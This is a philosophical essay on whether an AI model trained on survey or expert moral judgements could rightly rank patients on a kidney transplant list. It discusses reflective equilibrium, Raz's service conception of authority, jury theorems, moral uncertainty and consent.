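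Debunking arguments can also undermine too much. If evolution shaped all our values regardless of moral truth, then concern for suffering is as suspect as the drinking penalty, and the hospital has no basis for any list. Dale and Saad think arguments this broad are probably the least plausible kind. They note that some critics, including Berker, reject evolutionary debunking because it undermines too many other beliefs.

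### Judgements as what makes something right

The philosopher Sharon Street instead uses evolution to argue that moral truths depend on our attitudes. If they existed independently of our attitudes, she argues, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for natural selection to have led us to them. Dale and Saad compare morality on this view to etiquette. Nobody worries that evolution has misled us about good manners, because our attitudes determine what good manners are. If morality works the same way, facts about people's moral judgments might be what makes an act right.

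Relativism, in its simplest form, holds that an act is right in a society if most of its members approve of it. The hospital's inference follows easily from this view, but so does the implausible conclusion that the majority can never be wrong. Someone who opposed slavery in a society that approved of it would have been mistaken until enough people changed their minds.

The relativist also has to say which society counts. In the Moral Machine data on self-driving cars, the preference for saving the young was much weaker in one group of mostly Asian countries than elsewhere, and stronger in a group centred on Latin America. A patient belongs to a city, a country and perhaps a faith, whose members might rank her differently, and more survey data would not settle whose approval matters. LaCroix (2026) argues more generally that nobody can say whether a system is aligned without saying for whom,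 to what degree and by what standard.

Ideal-observer theories avoid the problem of the mistaken majority. In Roderick Firth's 1952 version, an act is right if an observer who knew all the facts and was perfectly impartial would approve of it. Most defenders of slavery were not impartial, so their approval does not make it right. But the company surveyed ordinary people who knew three or four facts about each patient. To apply the theory, the company would have to predict what these people would think if they knew all the facts and favoured nobody. It would also have to decide what an ideal observer is like, for example whether sympathy for a young mother counts as insight or partiality.

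Street's view has the same consequence, because Street takes moral truth to be what results from putting people's attitudes through a certain procedure. Each of these theories becomes more believable as it moves further from what people happen to say, but the survey then becomes less useful to the hospital.

### Judgements as a starting point for reflection

The bioethicist John Harris thinks the surveys should have no role. Savulescu and colleagues report that he called the Moral Machine work "useless" and said the idea that citizens or corporations might use sampled preferences to decide who lives was "outrageous in the extreme". On their account, he thinks policymakers should look to moral theory instead.

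They agree with him that preferences should not go straight into policy, but they doubt that moral theory alone can guide it, because the leading theories conflict. Utilitarians would divert the trolley, killing one person to save five, some deontologists would forbid it, and a strict egalitarian might toss a coin to give all six an equal chance. Officials could pick whichever theory matched what they already thought. Ignoring the public would also replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few", because moral theories themselves rest partly on intuitions, usually those of a few philosophers, who are swayed by the wording of a question much as other people are.

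This reply also raises a problem for Kim and colleagues, who cite the same evidence about ethicists as a reason not to train machines on ethicists' judgements. If ethicists' intuitions are unreliable as data, we need reason to believe that the principles ethicists defend do not depend on those intuitions.

Savulescu and colleagues build their alternative on reflective equilibrium, a method associated with John Rawls. Someone using it starts with considered judgements about particular cases and looks for principles that explain them. When a judgement and a principle conflict, they revise whichever seems less secure, and they continue until the judgements and principles all fit together. T. M. Scanlon has called reflective equilibrium "the only defensible method" in ethics. On this third bridge premise, a judgement gains authority when we still hold it after comparing it with everything else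 we have reason to believe.

Rawls's method is mainly for an individual. Savulescu and colleagues adapt it for public policy and call the result collective reflective equilibrium in practice. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers collect the public's judgements and screen them. They check that respondents represent the population, understood the question and had time to think, and that small changes of wording do not alter the answers.
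2. Where possible, citizens' juries discuss the issue, to clarify what people mean and which principles lie behind their answers.
3. A group of policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, scientists and members of the public compares the surviving judgements with the main moral theories and with professional guidelines. A preference gains weight with each theory that supports it.
4. The group drops preferences that most reasonable theories reject, however popular they are.
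5. The resulting policy goes into the ordinary democratic process.

They apply this to self-driving cars using three theories. One is a strict Kantian view, close to that of a German government commission, which would forbid any distinction by age, sex or other personal features. The others are utilitarianism and a contractualist test based on what people would choose if they did not know who they would be in the accident. They took the preference about disability from a separate study because the Moral Machine did not cover it.

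| Public preference | Strict Kantian view | Utilitarianism | Contractualism | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more lives | Against | For | For | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Save the young | Against | For | For, at least when ages differ widely | May count, perhaps only for large differences |
| Save women before men | Against | Against | Against | Discard |
| Save non-disabled people first | Against | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Perhaps for the most severe disabilities | Needs more evidence |

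That separate study asked 109 people about saving infants in intensive care. All but two would save five lives instead of one. When one infant would live much longer than another, participants usually chose that infant, but when the difference was small, such as 41 years against 40, they tended to prefer tossing a coin. The company's formula for the kidney list adds 0.05 points for every extra year, so it always puts the patient with 41 years first. Reflective equilibrium would give the hospital a reason to treat near-ties as ties, which the pairwise scores could not have suggested.

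Screening is harder than it looks. Most Moral Machine respondents were young, educated men who had found the website themselves. Savulescu and colleagues are reassured by the finding that age, sex, education and income made almost no difference to the answers. But that comparison includes only people who visited the site, and people who never visit such sites may think differently.

They would also correct what people say by looking at what they do. Behaviour can show that somebody answered carelessly, but it can also differ from a sincere moral judgement. In earlier research by the Moral Machine group, 76% of participants preferred cars to save the most lives, but they were keener to buy one that would protect themselves and their families. It would be odd to conclude from this that they did not think saving the most lives was right. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) questions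 the wider habit among AI developers of treating preferences as concrete expressions of values.

The method helps least when both ethical theories and the public are divided. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no "ready recipe" for a widespread intuition that some theories support and others reject. Past drinking is such a case. A utilitarian would ask only whether penalising drinkers leads to better results, while a contractualist might also ask what each patient deserves. The method therefore leaves open the part of the list that includes A and B.

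### Who may act on a correct verdict

Suppose, all the same, that the deliberators settle the question and that they are right. The hospital's argument now looks like this:

1. Most people judge that B should come before A.
2. What most people judge right, after suitable correction, is right.
3. So B ought to come before A.
4. So this hospital may put B before A.

The bridge premise in the second line lets us infer the third. The fourth needs another premise, about who may act on the answer. A's neighbour could reach the same verdict but would have no right to impose it, just as Joe has no right to impose his views on bail.

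The procedure proposed by Savulescu and colleagues produces a policy for a democratic process to consider. They hold that an unpopular law can be legitimate if the public had a part in making it, for instance by electing the lawmakers. A policy's match with public attitudes is a reason in its favour, but other reasons can outweigh it.

They also think public attitudes should count for more when reasonable people disagree than when ethical theories converge. Schuster and Kilov argue almost the opposite, that when reasonable people disagree, crowdsourced judgements provide neither enough evidence for a controversial answer nor the political legitimacy to act on it. The two positions are compatible if public attitudes can guide a choice among defensible policies without giving anyone the authority to impose one. The hospital needs public attitudes both to guide its choice and to give it that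 authority.

### Which judgements to describe

The company asked which of two patients should come first. It could have asked what a doctor ought to do, what a computer ought to do, or how a company ought to program a computer. Recent experiments suggest that the answers to these questions sometimes differ.

Kneer and Viehoff (2025) studied decisions similar to the kidney case, in which an agent allocating scarce resources could either be fair or produce the most benefit overall. Chen and Xie (2026) report in *The Alignment Target Problem* that people in the study more often thought an AI agent should choose fairness than thought a human should. If this holds for kidneys, the same person might want a surgeon to consider who would live longest but want a computer to go by waiting time.

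Chen and Xie studied how people judge those who design the machine. In August 2025 they gave 1,002 American adults a version of the trolley problem in which a runaway mine train will kill the four miners on board unless somebody diverts it onto a side rail, where it will kill one. Each participant read one of four descriptions. The first put a repairman at the switch, and the second put an advanced repair robot there. The third added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot. The fourth described the same robot but asked about the engineers, including whether they should program it to divert the train.

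For both the repairman and the plain robot, 71% of participants judged it permissible to divert the train. When the text mentioned the engineers, the figure fell to 62% for the robot and 63% for the engineers. When asked what should happen, 79% said the plain robot should divert the train, but only 65% said engineers should program a robot to do so. The difference between the engineers and the human repairman was smaller, and chance could more easily explain it. So the best-supported finding is that people judge a machine more strictly once they think about who made it.

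Chen and Xie offer two explanations. People may accept a tragic choice in an emergency but object to turning it into a standing rule, or they may object to giving such a choice to a machine at all. Both would apply to the hospital, which has turned thousands of separate choices into a rule and given it to a computer. The experiment was limited to one artificial dilemma and American participants, and it did not specify whether the engineers had written explicit rules or trained the robot on data.

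César Hidalgo's experiments point the same way. In *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, published in Scientific American, he reports that people judged machines more harshly than humans after accidents, especially when somebody was physically hurt. A statistical model of their answers suggested that people weigh harm and intention differently when they judge machines than when they judge humans.

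Even if the company ran all these surveys, it would have to choose between the results. Perhaps software should meet the standard that people set for a surgeon, since the patient cares about the kidney and not who or what ranked her. Perhaps it should instead meet the stricter standard they set for designers, since designers have time to think and affect many patients at once. These are moral arguments, so the company has to answer a normative question even to decide what to describe.

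### Public acceptance

The hospital could point out that people accept the list, instead of claiming that the public's judgements show what is right. It would then be relying on perceived legitimacy.

Max Weber held that every system of authority rests on "a belief by virtue of which persons exercising authority are lent prestige". He distinguished three grounds for this belief: tradition, a leader's personal charisma, and the legality of rules and offices. A transplant committee relies mostly on legality. Weber was explaining why people obey. According to the political philosopher Arthur Applbaum, whom Stone and Mittelstadt cite, Weber knew he was describing beliefs. Later writers blurred the difference between believing that someone has the right to rule and that person actually having it.

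Stone and Mittelstadt argue against equating legitimacy with people's belief in it. Someone who calls it illegitimate for the police to identify suspects by facial recognition means that the practice fails a condition it ought to meet, and is not predicting the result of an opinion poll. Similarly, patients who accept the committee's authority presumably think that the law gave it this job, or that it treats people fairly. If legitimacy consisted only of people's belief in it, that belief would not be about anything.

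Experiments suggest that people's beliefs about legitimacy depend on many things besides whether an authority is entitled to decide. Abiri describes a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021), who tested how people in China respond to the form of law without guaranteed rights or independent courts. Legal form alone made policies, even the censorship of online speech, seem more legitimate. Signs of fair treatment, such as a chance to be heard, had a larger effect.

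Acceptance can also change between the choice of a decision-maker and the decision. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions* describes an experiment with more than 200 people in Britain and Germany. Over 60% preferred an AI system to a human for decisions about redistributing money, but participants were less satisfied with the AI's decisions. Anyone who thinks acceptance makes a decision legitimate has to say whether the earlier preference or the later dissatisfaction counts.

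Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a laboratory test of whether people value having a say for its own sake. Participants earned a fixed sum by doing a tedious task and owed 30% of it in tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. By default, the recipient was chosen at random, but participants could pay to switch to a system that gave them some influence. All the money went to the most popular organisation under one system, to the top three under another, and to every organisation in proportion to its votes under a third. People paid more for systems that gave them more influence and evaded less tax under those systems.

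This is weaker support for participation than it looks, because most participants also believed, correctly, that the others would choose organisations they themselves found acceptable. Engel and colleagues concluded that people wanted a say mainly to get the result they preferred. Since most of them expected a good result, the experiment is less informative about people who expect to lose, or who have lost, like the patient near the bottom of the list.

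These findings fit the three reasons Stone and Mittelstadt give for expecting people's beliefs about an AI system's legitimacy to differ from its actual entitlement to decide: habit, the appearance of objectivity, and secrecy about how systems work. A hospital could use any of the three to raise approval of its list without changing the list.

Abiri accepts that recognition and entitlement are different but argues that regulators should aim for public recognition, since cooperation depends on it. Abiri proposes that institutions the public already treats as authoritative make the important rules, explain them in familiar forms, and give people a credible way to have decisions reconsidered. For the kidney list, a health authority might adopt the priorities after a public hearing and publish them in plain language with a record of every change. Patients could ask an impartial reviewer to reconsider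 their place by a fixed date.

The best argument for this approach is that many of the measures that win recognition are also ones patients could demand as a right, so a hospital that sought only acceptance might end up treating them better. Abiri also warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which an organisation publishes policies and appoints review boards that change very little. The Chinese study gives reason to take this warning seriously, because legal form raised approval without any of the substance. A hospital that wants only recognition has no reason to choose real review over a convincing display, unless patients can tell the difference.

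### What a description of opinion is good for

The survey can still reveal objections that a committee would otherwise miss. When Chen and Xie asked participants to explain their answers, about 12% of those judging the programmed robot objected to robots making life-or-death decisions at all. A yes-or-no question about the train would not have revealed this objection. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers used a language model to sort the explanations. But a hospital that found a similar objection among its own respondents would have to answer it, whether or not a majority agreed.

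Descriptions of opinion can also expose inconsistencies. Respondents might say that age should not matter and then choose the younger patient in every pair. The hospital could show them both results and ask which they want to keep. The committee's own record may also be inconsistent. If its members defend the list in public as a way to save the most years of life, but the drinking penalty regularly ranks patients with fewer expected years above patients with more, they have to change either the penalty or the defence.

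A hospital also has to know which rules people would accept. Suppose that two rules for allocating kidneys are equally defensible, and that most people slightly prefer the first while a large minority finds it intolerable. If nearly everyone could accept the second, that is a good reason to choose it. Pairwise choices do not reveal this, because they record which patient someone would put first, not how strongly they would object to the alternative. The company would have to ask people about the rules themselves, and it should include people on dialysis.

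## The view that better decisions earn authority

The hospital could defend the list by its results instead of by public opinion. Suppose that before the hospital bought the model, the committee ranked patients by hand, overlooked test results late in the day, and treated similar patients differently from week to week. If the list puts the right patient first more often than the committee did, the hospital might argue that this entitles it to use the list. After all, a patient can have good reason to follow a surgeon's advice without agreeing with it.

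This argument offers something the survey lacked, a premise about who may act on a moral verdict: those who decide better may decide.

### Raz's service conception

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the most influential version of this idea. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify people in subjecting their will to someone else's. Robert Paul Wolff had argued in 1970 that nothing could, because each of us has a duty to act on our own assessment of right and wrong. Raz answered that we sometimes act worse when we insist on our own assessment. A citizen has reason to pay a fair share towards roads and schools, but she can't work out alone what a fair share is. If she pays what the tax office asks, she will probably come closer to doing what she already had reason to do. Such an authority serves the people it directs, so Raz called his account the service conception.

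The core of this view is Raz's normal justification thesis, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004). It holds that the normal way to show that A has authority over B is to show that B is "likely better to comply with reasons which apply to him" by treating A's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) explains that for Raz these reasons are facts, and can apply to people who do not believe in them. A directive can therefore serve someone who thinks it is mistaken.

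Besides leading to better decisions, an authority must meet the independence condition, which requires that getting the matter right be more important than deciding it for oneself. Government psychologists might pick better friends for Alf than he would, but it matters more that he chooses them himself. The dependence thesis adds that directives should rest on reasons that already apply to the people they direct. For example, a tax office should base its rates on what citizens owe one another, not on what would please the minister.

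Raz also held that a directive replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons, which he called pre-emption. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable slides from the marina. A member who wants to use one on a quiet afternoon should not weigh the ban against the fun and the calm water, because the board has already considered such reasons and its rule replaces them. If members weighed the reasons again each time, they would reintroduce the mistakes the board was supposed to prevent. But a directive does not replace every reason. A manager's instruction can exclude an employee's opinion that another task would be more efficient, but perhaps not the fact that the task is dangerous.

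Authority of this kind covers only the people who would do better by following it, and only on the matters where they would. The kidney model might have authority over a tired junior doctor but not over an experienced transplant physician.

### The kidney list as an authority

On Raz's account, the committee may be right to change the list only twice in a year, as long as the list's ranking is better than the members' own would be. Patient A's past drinking already lowers A's place on the list, so a member who moves A down for drinking counts it twice. Raz would have members depart from the list only when it is clearly wrong, for example if it gives a patient the wrong blood type.

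Some writers have applied Raz directly to AI. Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, starts from Raz's distinction between a theoretical authority, which gives reasons to believe something, and a practical authority, which gives reasons to act. A program that estimates how long a patient would live with a new kidney could be a theoretical authority. The committee uses the list as a practical authority, letting it settle whom to treat. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), which discusses generative AI and lawmaking, reads Raz as giving parents, governments and experts the same basic kind of authority. On this reading, legal authority also depends on the norms of a legal system, so a model cannot acquire it just by being accurate.

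The dependence thesis causes a problem specific to models of moral judgement. As Kirby states it, an authority's commands must come from its own attempt to weigh the reasons that apply to its subjects. The kidney model only predicts which patient people would choose, so it makes no such attempt. Any authority here would have to belong to the hospital, which would need to weigh the reasons for ranking patients this way but has so far only bought the result.

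It is also unclear what the list directs the patient to do. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) point out that a self-driving car with a built-in speed limit simply goes slower, without commanding its passenger to do so. They think coercion is the more pressing worry about such systems, and that questions of authority arise only when systems issue commands or make claims on people. The patient near the bottom of the list goes without a kidney whether or not she accepts her place.

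A defender of Raz could reply that the patient does owe the other patients certain duties, such as not bribing her way up the queue. She is a poor judge of her own place in it, so she would probably meet those duties better by deferring to an impartial list. That seems right, but it would be equally true of any reasonably impartial list, so it doesn't show that this particular one deserves her respect.

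She would also need to be able to find out whether it does. Raz wrote in 2006 that "to exist authorities must be knowable", although Kirby finds passages elsewhere in Raz's work that suggest otherwise. The more that is at stake, the more thoroughly she should be able to investigate, and with a kidney a great deal is at stake. She cannot investigate if the company keeps the weights and test results secret. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) names three things that are often missing when institutions exercise power through computers: empirical verification, trust, and interests that match those of the people affected. Placani doubts that people can always know whether an authority is legitimate. They may be unable to tell whether getting a matter right is more important than deciding it for themselves, or whether following the authority helps them do what they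 have reason to do.

### Learning from experts

A model might be morally reliable because reliable people trained it. An early attempt to build such a model was MedEthEx, which Anderson, Anderson and Armen described in 2006. Schuster and Kilov explain that a medical ethicist trains it on situations a doctor might face, such as a patient refusing treatment. For each possible response, the ethicist rates how strongly four duties bear on it: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and acting justly. The ethicist also marks which response is right overall. The program then searches for a rule that reproduces all these verdicts and applies it to new cases.

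MedEthEx needs one definite answer for every training case. If a second ethicist rated the duties the same way but reached the opposite verdict, no rule could reproduce both verdicts. So the program can learn only what one ethicist would advise, and the hospital would have to choose that ethicist.

Choice models avoid this difficulty because they predict how likely an answer is. BAIT fits such a model to the judgements of professionals. A hospital could use it by showing its transplant doctors pairs of patients and estimating the weights behind their choices, as the company did with the public. In a master's dissertation, *The Possibility of Normative Moral Decision Making Artificial Intelligence*, Vierhout (2024) warns that relying on BAIT may leave out motives that are important but hard to identify, and may make moral decisions conservative. In the kidney case, for example, a model fitted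 to this year's judgements will keep giving this year's answers until someone collects new judgements, even if the doctors have changed their minds.

Both methods assume that some people are better than others at moral judgement. Peter Singer has argued that someone who knows the concepts and arguments, and has plenty of time to gather information and think, should reach a sound conclusion more often than someone who has neither. This is plausible, but a hospital can't use it to decide whom to believe, since philosophers with all these advantages disagree about particular cases, about principles and about what morality is. Schuster and Kilov contrast them with dermatologists, who can use a biopsy to settle a disagreement about whether a mole is cancerous.

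Transplant doctors have expertise that a biopsy or a survival record can confirm, but only in medicine. A model of their choices would mix that knowledge with their moral opinions. If it penalised past drinking, the penalty might reflect what the doctors know about failed transplants or their disapproval of drinking, and the fitted number would be the same either way. A hospital that wanted only the doctors' medical knowledge would do better to ask them how long each patient is likely to live and decide separately how much past behaviour should count.

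### Learning from crowds

Crowds sometimes judge better than their individual members, which makes it possible to get expert judgement without finding an expert. The standard argument for this is Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each voter is more likely than not to be right and judges independently, the majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

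Take eleven judges, each with a 0.6 chance of being right. The majority is right if six or more of them are. The chance that exactly k of them are right is

C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11 − k)

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of eleven. This comes to about 22% for six judges, 24% for seven and 18% for eight, with another 12% for nine or more. In total, the majority is right about 75% of the time, compared with 60% for a single judge. With 101 such judges the figure would be about 98%.

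By the same arithmetic, adding judges makes a correct majority less likely when each judge is more likely to be wrong than right. Surveying more people then makes the hospital more confident in the wrong answer. If each judge has a 0.4 chance of being right, eleven of them reach a correct majority only about 25% of the time, and 101 of them about 2%.

An overall accuracy figure can hide this. Suppose each judge is right 90% of the time on the easy half of the cases and 40% of the time on the hard half. Each judge then gets 65% of all cases right. The majority gets nearly all the easy cases right but only a quarter of the hard ones, or about 62% overall, so it is slightly less accurate than a single judge. A test of mostly easy cases would not reveal this, and the patient's place depends on the hard ones.

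Independence also matters, because if all eleven judges repeat what they read in the same newspaper, their majority is no more reliable than one judge. Steingrüber and Baum say that real groups almost never meet the theorem's original assumptions, though later versions have weakened them. They add that those who favour experts can also use the theorem, by holding the vote among experts. The theorem applies only if the question has a correct answer. That is an awkward assumption for anyone who turned to the public because nobody could say whether there was one.

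### Checking a contested verdict

Schuster and Kilov object that nobody can check whether a model is right in cases where people reasonably disagree. They compare moral models with face recognition. People often disagree about whose face is in a blurred photograph, but a system trained on clear photographs of the same person can identify it. Perhaps a system trained on easy moral cases could similarly learn to settle hard ones.

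We trust the face recogniser, however, because someone has tested it on photographs of people whose identities we know independently. Suppose it recognises Barack Obama even in blurred pictures but fails on clear pictures of the former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd, because the people who labelled its training data did not know his face. We then have good reason to trust it when it labels a new blurred picture as Obama, and little reason to rely on it for Rudd. In a disputed moral case, we cannot tell whether the model's moral judgement is reliable. The people who trained it might have been right about similar cases, or they might have shared a blind spot. In a society that glorifies youth, for example, most people might wrongly believe that it is right to endanger the old to protect the young, and training the model on more of their judgements would only reinforce the mistake.

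Measures of AI moral judgement do not close this gap, because they mostly record agreement with people. Delphi's score of 92.8% was its rate of agreement with crowdworkers. ETHICS, a common benchmark for whether a model's judgements match human values, covers relatively uncontroversial cases. Such tests can catch plain errors, such as Delphi's judgement that genocide was "okay" if it created jobs. Schuster and Kilov's objection does not depend on these errors, and they accept that later systems have improved a great deal on Delphi. Even a perfect score on every case that people agree about would not test a model's verdict on past drinking.

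The hospital might answer that the model only has to be better than the committee it replaced, and that the two can sometimes be compared without knowing the right answer. If the committee puts patient A before patient B on Monday and B before A on Tuesday, with nothing changed, it was wrong at least once, unless neither patient had the better claim. The model always ranks the two the same way, but this makes it either always right about them or always wrong, whereas a committee that wavers at random will be right about half the time.

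The objection also does not favour human judgement over AI. If contested verdicts cannot be independently checked, neither the committee nor an ethicist has a track record on them. Schuster and Kilov find encouragement in newer training methods that teach a model to reason before it answers, and these may let people examine its arguments. But a patient persuaded by a good argument about drinking would be following the reasons directly and would not need to treat the model as an authority.

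Some of these questions may not have a right answer. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, asks whether there is an objective answer to whether scarce health resources should go to those who are worst off or those who would benefit most. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, Kozlovski argues that one option can be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another. Someone torn between working as a musician and as an accountant may still be torn if the accountant's salary rises by $500, even though the extra money would have settled the choice had the two jobs been exactly equal. If two patients need the same kidney, and one is sicker but the other would live longer with it, an extra month of expected life for the second may not settle who should come first. In such cases a society decides what to prioritise, and a more accurate model doesn't help because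 there is no right answer for it to find.

Raz could still find a role for authority here. He thought the ability to coordinate people was a major source, perhaps the main one, of a political authority's legitimacy. Patients and doctors have reason to want one settled order even if several would be acceptable, just as drivers have reason to want everyone on the same side of the road. But any institution able to settle the order would provide this benefit, so it gives the hospital no particular reason to choose this company's model.

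### Acting without knowing which theory is right

Another way to reply to Schuster and Kilov is to accept that the hospital cannot find out which moral theory is correct and ask what it should do in the meantime. Steingrüber and Baum point to a rule that William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend, called maximising expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness under a moral theory is how strongly that theory supports it. To follow the rule, the hospital would multiply each option's choiceworthiness under each theory by the probability that the theory is true, add up the results for each option, and pick the option with the highest total.

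Return to patients A and B. A would gain ten more years from the kidney but used to drink heavily, and B did not. Suppose the hospital gives a 60% chance to the view that only benefit matters and a 40% chance to the view that people should bear responsibility for their past choices. It scores the options like this:

| Option | Benefit view (60%) | Responsibility view (40%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
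|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 10 | 0 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |
| B first | 0 | 20 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 20 = 8 |

The hospital thinks the benefit view is more likely to be true, but B goes first because more is at stake under the responsibility view. The rule can therefore protect a less popular view that a simple vote between theories would ignore. It also lets the hospital justify its choice without proving either theory.

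The order depends heavily on the 20 assigned to the responsibility view's support for B. If that number were 12, B's total would be 4.8 and A would go first; the order changes at 15. One theory counts years of life and the other counts something like desert, and neither provides a way to convert between them, so someone at the hospital or the company has to choose one. The probabilities are no easier to set, because 43% of the public would choose A, but that does not make it 43% likely that A should come first.

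Steingrüber and Baum observe that a choice made by this rule can be no better justified than the rule itself. They also leave open whether the rule offers the right kind of justification. A patient who loses out might agree that the hospital handled its uncertainty sensibly and still ask why the hospital's uncertainty and estimates should decide her place in the queue.

### Whether being better gives a right to decide

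These difficulties about evidence don't arise for Ana, the investor with the excellent record, because Ben can check her returns, and they are better than his. She still has no right to manage his money. Stone and Mittelstadt, who use this example, add that being good at chess or at spotting the fastest supermarket queue doesn't entitle anyone to make such choices for other people.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall used a similar case to challenge Raz. A financial adviser gives instructions, and the client would do better by following them than by investing on her own judgement, so the adviser seems to meet the normal justification thesis. Yet if the client ignores the instructions, she may be foolish, but she does not have to answer to the adviser, who has no standing to demand that she comply.

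Raz replied that the adviser may be giving only conditional advice, about what to do if the client wants more money, and the client is free not to want it. He also replied that the independence condition may apply, because people should often decide for themselves how to run their own lives. Finally, he denied that a duty to follow someone's directives always gives that person a right to obedience. The independence condition is the simplest answer in Ben's case, since he is entitled to decide what to do with his savings, even if he wastes them.

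It does less for the kidney patient, who has no such claim over the queue. Instrumentalists such as Raz and Richard Arneson, who judge power by what it achieves, can therefore agree about Ben and still want the best available ranking to govern the queue. But on their view, the list has to do better than every feasible alternative, including a published points system or a lottery for near-ties, not just the committee at its worst. If hearings or appeals would improve the ranking, the hospital should hold them.

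Thomas Christiano adapts an example by Bernard Williams into a harder case for Raz. George opposes the Nazis, and they ask him to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he knows he will be worse at it than anyone else they could appoint. He has most reason to slow down production, and he does so by following their orders incompetently. The normal justification thesis then seems to imply that the Nazis have authority over him. Nathan Adams would avoid this by requiring an authority to be trustworthy and to accept the responsibility that comes with directing people. Others would require it to belong to a minimally just system. Either requirement blocks the conclusion that the Nazis have authority over George, but it also means that good results from obedience are no longer enough to establish authority.

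Scott Hershovitz raises the related objection that Raz's thesis does not rule out rational and expert dictators. *The Limits of Razian Authority* finds this more powerful than the complaint that Raz puts no limits on what an authority may order. The company in the kidney case could become such a dictator on a small scale. Suppose a rival builds a better model, breaks into the hospital's computers and replaces the list. If better decisions were enough for authority, the rival would gain it as soon as its model made better decisions than the old one.

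An instrumentalist can usually justify forbidding such takeovers, because they would probably cause disorder and soon leave patients with no reason to trust the queue. But the takeover seems wrong even if it goes smoothly and the new list is better, because nobody gave the rival the job. *The Role of Authority* makes the general point that being able to do what an authority does is not enough to be one.

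Critics of Raz have often said that political authority requires a special bond between rulers and ruled, and Raz considered whether consent or a sense of belonging could provide it. Kirby explains that, for Raz, these can justify an authority that would otherwise fall just short, but generally not one that fails to help people do what they have reason to do. Whether the patient consented to the kidney list or refused it would therefore generally matter only if the list fell just short of being good enough.

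## The view that those affected must consent

On an older view than Raz's, authority comes from consent. John Locke held that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can come under another person's political power without agreeing to it.

When Ben asks Ana to manage his savings, he gives her a right to do so that her talent alone did not. Her decisions now carry out his choice, and he can usually take the job away. Stone and Mittelstadt explain how the same idea applies to the state. If I give up some freedom because I judge that doing so serves my interests, the state's power over me extends my freedom instead of suppressing it.

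### Consent as the source of authority

The philosopher A. John Simmons is the best-known modern defender of this view. He distinguishes whether an institution is worth having from whether it has a right to direct a particular person. A firm may offer an excellent service at a fair price, which is a good reason to let it stay in business, but it isn't entitled to bill someone who has had no dealings with it. Simmons thinks the same is true of states. Since few people have ever agreed to their state's power, he concludes that existing states are not legitimate over most of their citizens, though the citizens may have other good reasons to obey many laws.

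Defenders of existing states often reply that people consent tacitly, by staying in the country. Simmons agrees that silence can count as consent. If the chairman of a board moves a meeting to Tuesday, asks for objections and hears none, the members have agreed. But they knew that he was asking, they had time to speak, and objecting would have been easy and done them little harm. Staying in a country seldom meets these conditions. Hume compared it to staying on a ship after being carried aboard asleep, when the only way off is to jump into the sea.

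The patient near the bottom of the kidney list has not objected either. But nobody asked her, and leaving the list would mean giving up her chance of a kidney there.

### What valid consent requires

Stone and Mittelstadt hold that consent must be informed and voluntary, and that it is voluntary only if the person has a reasonable alternative. Medical ethics also requires competence, the ability to understand a choice and weigh it. Besides the kidney patient, two other examples are a man whose bank uses a model to accept or refuse loans, and a defendant whose judge consults a risk score before setting bail.

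All three may lack information. People often do not know that an AI system is involved, so they cannot consent to its use. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* reports that patients rarely hear about it when AI has contributed materially to a finding. Better notices could solve this, but explaining what a system does is harder. Some models combine millions of features, and Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that explanations can give most people more than a simplified picture of them. The kidney formula is much simpler, and the hospital could print its weights on one page. But the patient could understand every weight and still not know how much longer she will wait under this list than under another.

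This standard may be too strict. People validly consent to a general anaesthetic without knowing how it works, because they know its purpose, its main risks and the alternatives. By that test, the loan applicant needs to know that software will decide, which facts it uses, how often it wrongly refuses people like him, and what he can do about a refusal, all of which a bank could tell him.

The loan applicant is probably competent to consent. Advanced kidney disease can impair a patient's thinking, and a child on the transplant waiting list needs someone else to decide. The defendant may understand the choice and still not be free to make it. If the court offers him a hearing today with the risk score or a hearing without it after another week in jail, his agreement counts for little.

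The defendant also has no alternative, since he cannot take his case to a different court. Stone and Mittelstadt describe two other ways people can lack an alternative. Every provider in a sector may use AI, or the one that doesn't may be too far away to be practical. The kidney patient could be in either position, depending on how many hospitals have bought the model. The loan applicant might find another lender, but that depends on how much money he has.

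### Why the poorest are most exposed

Suppose two people apply to the same bank for a loan. One has savings and could easily borrow from a lender whose staff read each application. The other needs the money for rent, and every other lender has refused her. Both sign the same form, and the same model assesses them. If consent is the test, the bank's power can be legitimate over the first applicant but not over the second, because she had no real alternative.

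Stone and Mittelstadt expect this pattern to hold generally. Socially and economically marginalised people have fewer reasonable alternatives, so they will more often be subject to systems they have not validly agreed to.

A defender of consent can reply that the theory identifies a real wrong, because the second applicant is at the bank's mercy and the first is not. That seems right, but the theory is less helpful about the remedy. The bank could meet the theory's standard by refusing to deal with anyone who has nowhere else to go, which would leave the second applicant worse off. She needs another lender or limits on what this one may do, and asking for her consent provides neither.

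### The other patients on the list

Even with perfect disclosure and a choice of hospitals, one patient's consent would not be enough to authorise a ranking. A patient's consent to surgery covers only that patient's own body, but a ranking always concerns at least two people. Patient B's agreement to the list does not authorise the hospital to put patient A lower, because B has no right to give away A's place.

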